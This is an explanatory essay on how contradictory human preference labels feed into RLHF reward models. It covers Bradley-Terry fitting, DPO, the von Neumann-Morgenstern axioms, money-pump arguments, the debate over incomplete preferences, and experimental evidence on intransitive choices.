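# Incoherent human preferences as training objectives for AI systems, and how they can be repaired

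## From human answers to a training objective

A person's preferences are incoherent when they contradict one another. Someone may prefer one answer today and the other a few days later, prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A (a cycle), or choose differently when the question is reworded. Economists and psychologists have long studied such contradictions. They also matter to AI developers, who train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on what people say they prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid workers, called labellers, compare the language model's answers. A second model, the reward model, is trained on these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

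If answer A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C, even if the labellers preferred C to A. The scores therefore cannot preserve circular preferences. In an ordinary pipeline, the way these contradictions are resolved often depends on accidents of data collection, such as which pairs of answers the labellers happened to see.

### Ways of asking

Preference elicitation means learning a person's preferences through questions, ratings, rankings, choices or observed behaviour. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want any format to be natural for people to use, informative about their values, and usable for training. These requirements conflict. A comment in a text box is natural and informative but hard to train on with the methods of 2024, while a bare choice between two answers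 is easy to train on but conveys very little about a person's values.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge the outputs of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A labeller might see an instruction to summarize a news article, followed by several machine-written summaries. She first rates each summary from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content or gives harmful advice. She then ranks the summaries from best to worst. For the reward model's training data, labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but OpenAI dropped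 the ties before training the reward model.

The simplest alternative to sorting is a choice between two options. In a robotics experiment from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers watched pairs of animations and pressed the left or right arrow key for the better one. They could press the space bar for "equal", but they were asked to try to avoid it, and the screen showed each animation's total reward as a guide for doubtful pairs. A volunteer with no preference could follow the reward totals, and the data would record a preference the volunteer didn't have.

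Some interfaces also have people rate how much better one option is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Developers mostly keep only which answer won. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, where the gains had shrunk. However, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites results in which graded comparisons outperformed those that recorded only the winner.

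A rating expresses strength of preference directly, but labellers may use the scale differently, so one labeller's 5 may be another's 6. The standard gamble, a method from economics and health research, avoids this problem. The researcher fixes a best and a worst outcome, say full health and death, and offers a choice between living with some illness for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. She adjusts p until the person finds the two equally attractive. If that happens at p = 0.8, the illness has a utility of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure takes several questions per option and assumes that people handle probabilities consistently, so it is poorly suited to judging tens of thousands of chatbot answers.

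Behaviour is also evidence of preferences. Someone who writes an example answer has chosen it over everything else she could have written, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) analyses such demonstrations as choices. The method assumes that the researcher knows all the options, which nobody does for free text.

| Form | Strength of preference | Tie | "Cannot say" | Cycle in one set of answers |
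|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Only on a graded scale | Only if the interface offers it | Only by skipping | Possible |
| Rating | Yes, on a private scale | Equal scores | No; a range such as 7 to 9 comes closest | Impossible |
| Ranking | No | Only if options can share a rank | Only by leaving options out | Impossible |
| Standard gamble | Yes | Same p for both | No | Impossible |
| Observed behaviour | Only through how often each choice occurs | No | No | Possible |

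The property in the last column affects how consistent a dataset looks. A labeller who ranks nine summaries without ties supplies 36 comparisons that cannot contradict one another, because they all come from a single ordering. If she judged the same 36 pairs one at a time, she could produce as many as 30 three-way cycles. Some of the apparent consistency of ranked data therefore comes from the ranking format rather than from the labeller's preferences.

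"Cannot say" fares worst in the table. It means that a person has made no judgement, whereas a tie is a judgement that two options are equally good. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations merged the two by requiring labellers to mark outputs as tied when they were harmful or untruthful in different ways and it was unclear which would do more harm. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive once their answers had moral implications. If a form offers only two options, it records these people as having chosen one.

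Changes in instructions can also reverse a labeller's rankings. OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A labeller who correctly followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference relation records which options a person prefers to others. Zeng and colleagues require it to be complete, so that every pair of options has an answer, and transitive, so that the answers never form a circle. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Machine-learning researchers call this a reward function.

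Since real people do not answer identically every time, the standard model adds chance. It bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. Suppose r_A is 2 and r_B is 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is 0.368, and the probability is 1/1.368, or about 73%. With equal rewards it is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Only the gap counts: rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted its scores so that the answers written by its labellers averaged zero.

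Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of perception. Each option has a fixed reward, but at the moment of choice the person perceives that reward plus a random error, and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. This model treats every reversal as an error in perception, so the formula treats a labeller whose attention wandered, a labeller who changed her mind, and two labellers with opposed values the same way.

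The formula also links its predictions for different pairs. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the two reward gaps add up to 2, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If most people actually prefer C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce all three results, and the fitted rewards can only approximate them.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Suppose 73 of 100 labellers choose A and 27 choose B. If p is the probability of choosing A, the probability of this record is proportional to p^73 × (1 − p)^27, which is highest at p = 0.73. The best gap between the rewards for A and B is then ln(73/27), or about 0.99. During fitting, each label for A pushes the gap up and each label for B pushes it down, with a force equal to the probability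 the model currently gives to the opposite answer. At the best fit, 73 labels push up with a force of 0.27 each and 27 push down with a force of 0.73 each, so the totals are equal.

A reward model for text does this with a neural network. Developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters to minimize the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) over all the comparisons. A pair seldom has 100 labels. In the basic version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, one person ranks the answers to each prompt, so an answer's score depends heavily on what the network has learned from other people's judgements of other answers.

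### From scores to a trained system

Ouyang and colleagues describe the full procedure for InstructGPT, which has three steps. OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text, and used supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. It then collected rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to those rankings. In the last step, which used no human labels, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

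In the last step, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable. In the optimal solution, the probability of each answer equals its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

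This can turn a near-even split among labellers into something close to a fixed habit of the trained model. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that labellers split 52.5 to 47.5 between them. In the ideal solution, the model gives the higher-reward answer exp(5), or about 148, times as often as the other. Actual training only approximates that solution, but it still matters a good deal which way a contradiction in the data tips the score.

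Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), removed the need for a separate reward model. They rearranged the equation for the ideal solution to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. An answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving that answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so this term cancels in the difference between their rewards. Developers can put that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. DPO still uses a reward, implicit in the model's own probabilities, and still relies on the assumption that people's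 answers are noisy readings of one consistent set of scores.

### What human comparisons still do

RLHF dominated discussion of chatbot training in early 2023. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats it as one part of a longer process, used chiefly for style and for qualities that are hard to specify. In supervised fine-tuning, text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that AI-made comparison labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still pay for human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. His account is better supported for open projects such as Tülu 3, which he worked on at the Allen Institute for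 AI, than for the closed laboratories, which disclose little about their labelling.

With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparison. In Constitutional AI, an early version from Anthropic, the judging model is given a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and some written principles. Developers record the probability that it outputs each letter and train the reward model on those probabilities. According to Lambert, GPT-4-class models were the first to judge reliably. The rest of the pipeline is the same as with human judges, with one reward fitted to many comparisons.

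Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgments with automatic checks. For example, a program tests whether a mathematical answer is correct, and the result is the reward. Lambert and his colleagues coined the name in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the method with its R1 model. About 5% of R1's computation went to this kind of later training, and the share has grown since then. Where an answer key exists, nobody needs to ask which solution people prefer, so contradictions in their preferences don't affect the reward. But there is no answer key for tone, tact, the right length of an answer, or most questions of value.

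### Where to handle a contradiction

Developers can deal with contradictions at three stages. When collecting answers, they can offer a "cannot say" button, show the same pair to the same person twice, or request a ranking instead of separate choices. When preparing the data, they can delete, reverse or reweight comparisons, as OpenAI did in a small way by discarding ties, or merge several people's rankings by an explicit voting rule, as Conitzer and colleagues propose. When training, they can change how the fit treats conflicting labels or stop using a single score. The last two stages depend on what developers recorded in the first. If a labeller presses the same key for a firm choice and for a guess, developers cannot tell from that one label which it was.

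## What makes preferences coherent, and why a reward needs it

Whether two answers contradict each other depends on the rules we expect preferences to follow. The standard rules are four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They apply to gambles, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a gamble with a probability of 1.

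### The four axioms

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Being equally happy to eat an apple or a banana is therefore compatible with completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses a harder case, choosing between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. A person may be unwilling to call either career at least as good as the other. Her preferences are then incomplete, and a labelling form would need a "cannot say" option to record them.

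Transitivity means that if a person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. An example in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows how easily someone can break this rule. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

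Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change how a person ranks them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two coins that are equally likely to land heads. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should want to flip the first coin, however likely heads is.

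The last axiom, continuity, requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who would accept no risk of death for the second bar. No mixture of two candy bars and death is exactly as good to her as one bar, so her preferences violate continuity. Many people would answer this way if asked, though many of them accept a small risk of death when they cross busy roads to buy sweets.

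Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them in the following way. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

u(gamble) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and she prefers whichever gamble has the higher utility. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary. The standard gamble depends on this theorem. Continuity guarantees that some probability makes the patient indifferent, and independence allows the researcher to use the resulting 0.8 when the same illness turns up in other gambles.

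Rewards are numbers, so they satisfy the first two axioms automatically. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* points out that people can break only these two axioms when the options involve no chance, so a labeller comparing two finished answers cannot break the others.

Independence and continuity matter in training because RLHF maximizes the average reward over a model's possible answers, and an average reflects people's preferences only if the rewards behave like von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. But Bradley-Terry rewards come from how often people choose one answer over another, not from questions about gambles. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a misspelling to the same answer with one, so the fitted reward gap is large although little is at stake. If labellers split evenly over which of two medical answers is safer, the gap is close to zero even if one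 of the answers could kill someone.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win, and four ways of paying out:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
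| R | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| S | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

P gives $1 million for certain. Q gives a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. R gives a 0.11 chance of $1 million, and S gives a 0.10 chance of $5 million. Many people prefer P to Q and S to R.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring P to Q means

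u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring S to R means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

which is the opposite of the earlier result.

People who choose this way can reason that P removes any chance of winning nothing, whereas R and S will probably both pay nothing, so one extra percentage point of risk hardly seems to matter. The table's last column shows the case for independence. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in P as in Q, and the same in R as in S, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. Without that column, the choice between P and Q is identical to the choice between R and S.

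Gustafsson argues that the Allais preferences also cost money. Suppose a woman who has them holds a ticket for a coin toss that gives her R on heads and Q on tails. After the toss, a dealer will let her swap R for S, or Q for P, for $10. She knows that she will pay in either case. But a coin toss between S and P gives the same chances of each prize as one between R and Q, so the swaps leave her with the same prospects, minus $10. If the dealer offers beforehand to go away for $5, she should accept. She then pays $5 to keep a coin toss that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

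### Goals that unfold over time

A chatbot's answer usually gets one score. Robots and game-playing programs act step by step, and their developers typically give them a reward at each step and train them to maximize the total. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out what preferences must be like for this "reward hypothesis" to hold.

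A history is a record of everything an agent observed and did, in order. If someone's preferences between gambles over histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the utility that the step adds. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before, so computing it could require remembering the entire past. Developers generally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

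For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Strength of preference may seem to need numbers already, but gambles can express it. A beats B by as much as C beats D exactly when the person is indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history has the form

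u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step t and h is whatever follows.

When γ is 1, this has the odd-sounding consequence that someone facing a coin toss between a wonderful week and a dull one must not care which of the two starts with a visit to the dentist. Discounts below 1 relax that requirement, but no discount can accommodate a person who prefers pasta to soup except on the day after she has eaten pasta. Having pasta the day before either meal reverses her ranking, and multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it.

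Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. One has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state, such as a robot that passes through two rooms and must press the left button in one and the right button in the other. If left and right earn a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second, the acceptable behaviours earn a + d and b + c, while the unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable behaviours cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. In a grid, "always move in the same direction" fails for a similar reason.

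To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Including the button already pressed in the description of the second room fixes the two-room example. A language model's reward model already takes earlier text into account because it scores the prompt and the whole answer together, so it can penalize a last paragraph for repeating the first. The problem is more likely to arise when developers reward single steps.

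A longer memory does not rescue constrained goals, where the aim is to maximize one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues show with a small abstract environment that such goals can violate independence. A taxi company can do the same. Suppose it wants as much income as possible, provided that the average safety margin is not negative:

| Route plan | Income | Safety margin |
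|---|---|---|
| Slow | $10 | 0 |
| Fast | $30 | −1 |
| Stay parked | $0 | +1 |
| Half slow, half parked | $5 | +0.5 |
| Half fast, half parked | $15 | 0 |

The company prefers slow to fast because fast breaks the limit. Mixing each with an equal chance of staying parked reverses this preference, because both mixtures are within the limit and the fast one earns more. The company's preferences also violate continuity. A scenic route that earns $5 with a margin of 0 would rank below slow and above fast, but any mixture of slow and fast breaks the limit, however small the share of fast, so no mixture is exactly as good as the scenic route. An AI developer who wants the most helpful model whose average harmfulness stays below some threshold has a goal of the same form.

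Goals that penalize risk can break the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, and its goal is a high total with little variation. If the penalty on variation is large enough, the agent should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the best action depends on the past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

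Bowling and colleagues also respond to the objection that real people don't satisfy these axioms. They argue that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour in pursuing them, and that their theorem concerns the goals. This may be a fair defence of the theorem, but it is little help to the developer of a reward model, whose only evidence about the goals is the choices people made when asked.

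### The money pump

The classic argument for coherent preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that someone with circular preferences accepts one at a time and that leaves her where she started, but with less money. Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, credits it to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In Gustafsson's version, an academic in 1955 is negotiating with a corrupt dean over three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to her than the prestige.

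She holds contract A. The dean offers her C for A plus $20, and she accepts. He then offers her B for C plus $20, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers her A for B plus $20, and she accepts. She now has the contract she started with and has paid the dean $60.

This works only if she considers each offer as though it were the last. If she knows the whole sequence in advance, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 less. She would rather have C and $20 less, so she stops after the first trade. She has then paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one, and nobody has exploited her.

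However, the dean can defeat this foresight by changing the order of his offers. He first demands $20 to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, to swap A for C. She works out that she would accept C at the last offer, so at the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her initial choice is therefore between A minus $20 and B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump, and the dean needs no information that she lacks.

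She could still escape by being resolute, which means planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. Gustafsson objects that, at the last offer, she would turn down C for A even though she prefers C, all things considered. If she avoids this conflict by ceasing to prefer C, she has given up her cyclic preferences, which is the result the argument was meant to produce. The first objection depends on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which the rational choice at any point depends only on what the person can still reach from there. Someone who thinks that a past decision can itself be a reason to act will not accept this principle.

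The argument has a narrower reach than its fame suggests. As Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes, the classic version covers only circles of strict preference. A coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one, violates transitivity without having such a circle. Gustafsson turns her case into one by offering gambles on a three-way draw:

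| Gamble | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| G | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| H | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

F is as good to her as G on the first two draws and better on the third, so she should prefer F to G. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G to H and H to F, so a dealer can keep taking her money by charging her a little for each trade around the cycle.

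Gustafsson also thinks that preferences that would force a person to waste money in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even if no one ever meets such a dealer. An engineer may reasonably care how likely such a meeting is, because people with circular preferences about sugar rarely go broke, and a chatbot loses nothing this way if it never meets a dealer.

### Incomplete preferences and the dispute over them

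Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk adopting a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examined the theorems these writers cite and found none with this conclusion. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links axioms to a utility function and is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are about exploitation, but they are not theorems, since they rest on assumptions that one can deny.

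His main target is completeness. He says a person has a preferential gap between two options when she doesn't rank them at all. Adding a small bonus to one option helps distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

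A dealer can try to exploit such a gap. He offers the woman the album in exchange for her egg. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. He then offers to return the egg if she pays him a dollar. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either, so she may accept again and end up with her original egg and one dollar less. But she doesn't have to accept both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she turned down earlier. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, the policy makes her immune to every money pump against incomplete preferences and never makes her act against a preference.

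Gustafsson replied in a comment that she has no reason to follow the policy when the second offer arrives. The free egg is gone by then, and none of her remaining options is better than the egg minus a dollar. He also describes a money pump that does not depend on luck. The dealer first asks for $1 to leave her with the egg. If she refuses, he asks for $2. If she refuses again, he offers the album, and then, as a last offer, the album minus a dollar. She might take the album minus a dollar at the last offer, so a cautious person would accept the album one step earlier. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus $2, so when the dealer asks for $2, she might pay or go on to the album. Refusing to pay $1 at the start can therefore lead to paying $2 but never to anything she prefers to paying $1, so a cautious person would pay the $1. Under Thornley's policy she would never pay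 $2 after refusing to pay $1, so she can safely refuse the first demand. Both sides agree on what follows from each view, but they disagree about Decision-Tree Separability, that is, whether options she has already given up may guide her choice.

Another reply to Thornley is that an agent following his policy gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. This is partly right, but how the agent ends up behaving depends on the order of the offers. If the woman swaps the egg for the album, she will afterwards refuse a slightly worse egg, whereas if she swaps the album for the egg, she will refuse a slightly worse album.

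Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does. Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. But his arguments against circles of strict preference and against the Allais choices do not assume completeness. If Thornley is right, a labeller who says "cannot say" is not being irrational, but one who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A still faces the Upfront Money Pump. This position seems the sounder one on the evidence so far, and it gives developers a reason to record the two kinds of answer separately.

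### Which way to become coherent

If the academic accepts the argument and wants to fix her preferences, she can reverse her preference for A over B, B over C, or C over A. Each reversal gives her a consistent ranking, but each ranking puts a different contract first. The money pump gives her no reason to choose one ranking over another.

She may not even have lost anything by her own standards. She ended up $60 poorer, but she considered each of the three trades an improvement, and it is unclear why the single loss should count for more than the three gains. In a more extreme case, someone considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. She can trade an apple for $2, then the $2 for two apples, and repeat this to get any number of apples through trades she considers even. The same trades in reverse take her from two apples back to one. By her own standards, every number of apples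 is as good as every other, so she can't say that the reverse trades harm her.

Most people's inconsistencies don't spread like this, because their other preferences are stable. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes an AI assistant serving a gambling addict. The assistant may notice that he has a circular preference that loses him money at the casino, although he cares about money elsewhere. His other preferences suggest which part of the circle to give up. The same essay suggests why AI systems might become more coherent: designers want predictable behaviour, competitors exploit inconsistent agents, and a system that can modify itself may want to waste less. These are reasons to have some consistent ranking, but they don't determine which contract the academic should want most.

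### Acting on answers and acting on a fitted reward

Suppose the academic hands the negotiation to a software agent and tells it her three preferences. If the agent looks up the relevant preference each time the dean makes an offer, it will pay him $60, as she did, and keep paying as long as he makes offers.

If developers instead fit a reward to her preferences and build an agent that maximizes it, the dean's scheme fails. Let r_A, r_B and r_C be the fitted rewards, and let k be the reward value of $20. The agent accepts the first trade only if r_C − r_A exceeds k, the second only if r_B − r_C exceeds k, and the third only if r_A − r_B exceeds k. These three differences add to zero, so they cannot all exceed a positive k, and the agent refuses at least one trade. This holds for any rewards, including badly fitted ones.

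A language model trained on such a reward only approximates this ideal agent. It picks its answers partly at random, and it may not have learned to pursue the reward in situations unlike those in its training, so it can still contradict itself. But its training objective contains no circular preferences for anyone to exploit.

The academic bears the consequences of the contradiction. If the fit puts A above B and B above C, the agent will refuse to trade contract A for contract C every time the dean offers, even free of charge, although the academic said she preferred C. With slightly different data, such as a few more labels on one of the three pairs, the fit might have put C first, and an equally consistent agent would have accepted the trade.

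## How often human preference labels contradict one another

The academic with three contracts is a made-up example, but psychologists have looked for real people with circular preferences since the 1950s. The early experiments found no convincing cases. The best-known evidence of circular preferences comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which used options designed to produce them.

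### Circular choices between gambles

Tversky used five gambles. Each paid a single prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles such as A and B look almost the same, so he expected people to choose the larger prize. The discs for A and E are easy to tell apart, so he expected people to choose the better chance of winning. Anyone who chooses this way prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, but E to A.

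Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times in total, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers hard to remember. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose A over E only 15% of the time.

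Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students had circular preferences, and for five of them his statistical test ruled out chance. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. One explained that he chose the gamble with the larger prize unless the chances of winning were far enough apart, in which case he chose the one with the better chance. He doubted that this could make his preferences circular.

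In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again screened the students and kept 15 of 36. About 31% of the triples he examined were circular, compared with the 20% he would expect from people who had consistent rankings but sometimes chose against them. When Tversky showed one student the circles in his choices, the student replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

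These results show that circles can occur, but they are weak evidence of how common circles are, and Tversky did not claim otherwise. He had screened out more than half of the volunteers, and the rate depended heavily on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 unscreened students, 13 showed the pattern with the gambles above, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

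Labellers could easily follow the same rule as the students. Suppose a labeller chooses the more accurate answer unless the difference is too small to be sure of, in which case she chooses the more readable one. If each answer in a series is slightly more accurate and slightly harder to read than the one before, she will choose the more readable answer in every neighbouring pair but the more accurate one when she compares the first and last. Tversky thought people are more likely to compare options quality by quality when the layout puts each quality side by side.

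### A circle or a changing ranking

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most of this evidence shows only that people's preferences vary. In their main example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni center, the library or the coffee shop. She picks whichever is closer to where she has just taught:

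| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

Over many weeks, a person chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences are circular by Tversky's standard, but on any given day she ranks the three places without contradiction.

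To separate the two cases, Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person always has some ranking without circles, though it may change from one moment to the next. Suppose she chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. Each preference fails at no more than 10% of moments, so both hold at 80% of moments or more, and at all of those she must rank x above z. In general,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

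The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 70% of the time, would get 1.1. That is over the limit, so no mixture of rankings can produce those choices, even though they are transitive by Tversky's standard.

The Harvard student described above chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60% and A over E 15%, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But he made only 20 choices per pair, so he could have exceeded the limit by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that someone who never had a circular preference could show violations this large about 34% of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students had violations too large to attribute to chance.

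They then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and paperbacks. Of the 54 resulting sets of answers, two violated the limit significantly, both from the same person. Chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold. The same test detected 77% of the violations that the researchers simulated, so the experiment was sensitive enough to find circles.

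Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, also criticize Tversky's statistics, because his analysis did not let each participant have a different true ranking. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and colleagues in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out the possibility of changing rankings. On balance, Regenwetter and colleagues seem right that the gambling experiments show stable circles in one person's preferences to be rare, even with options built to produce them.

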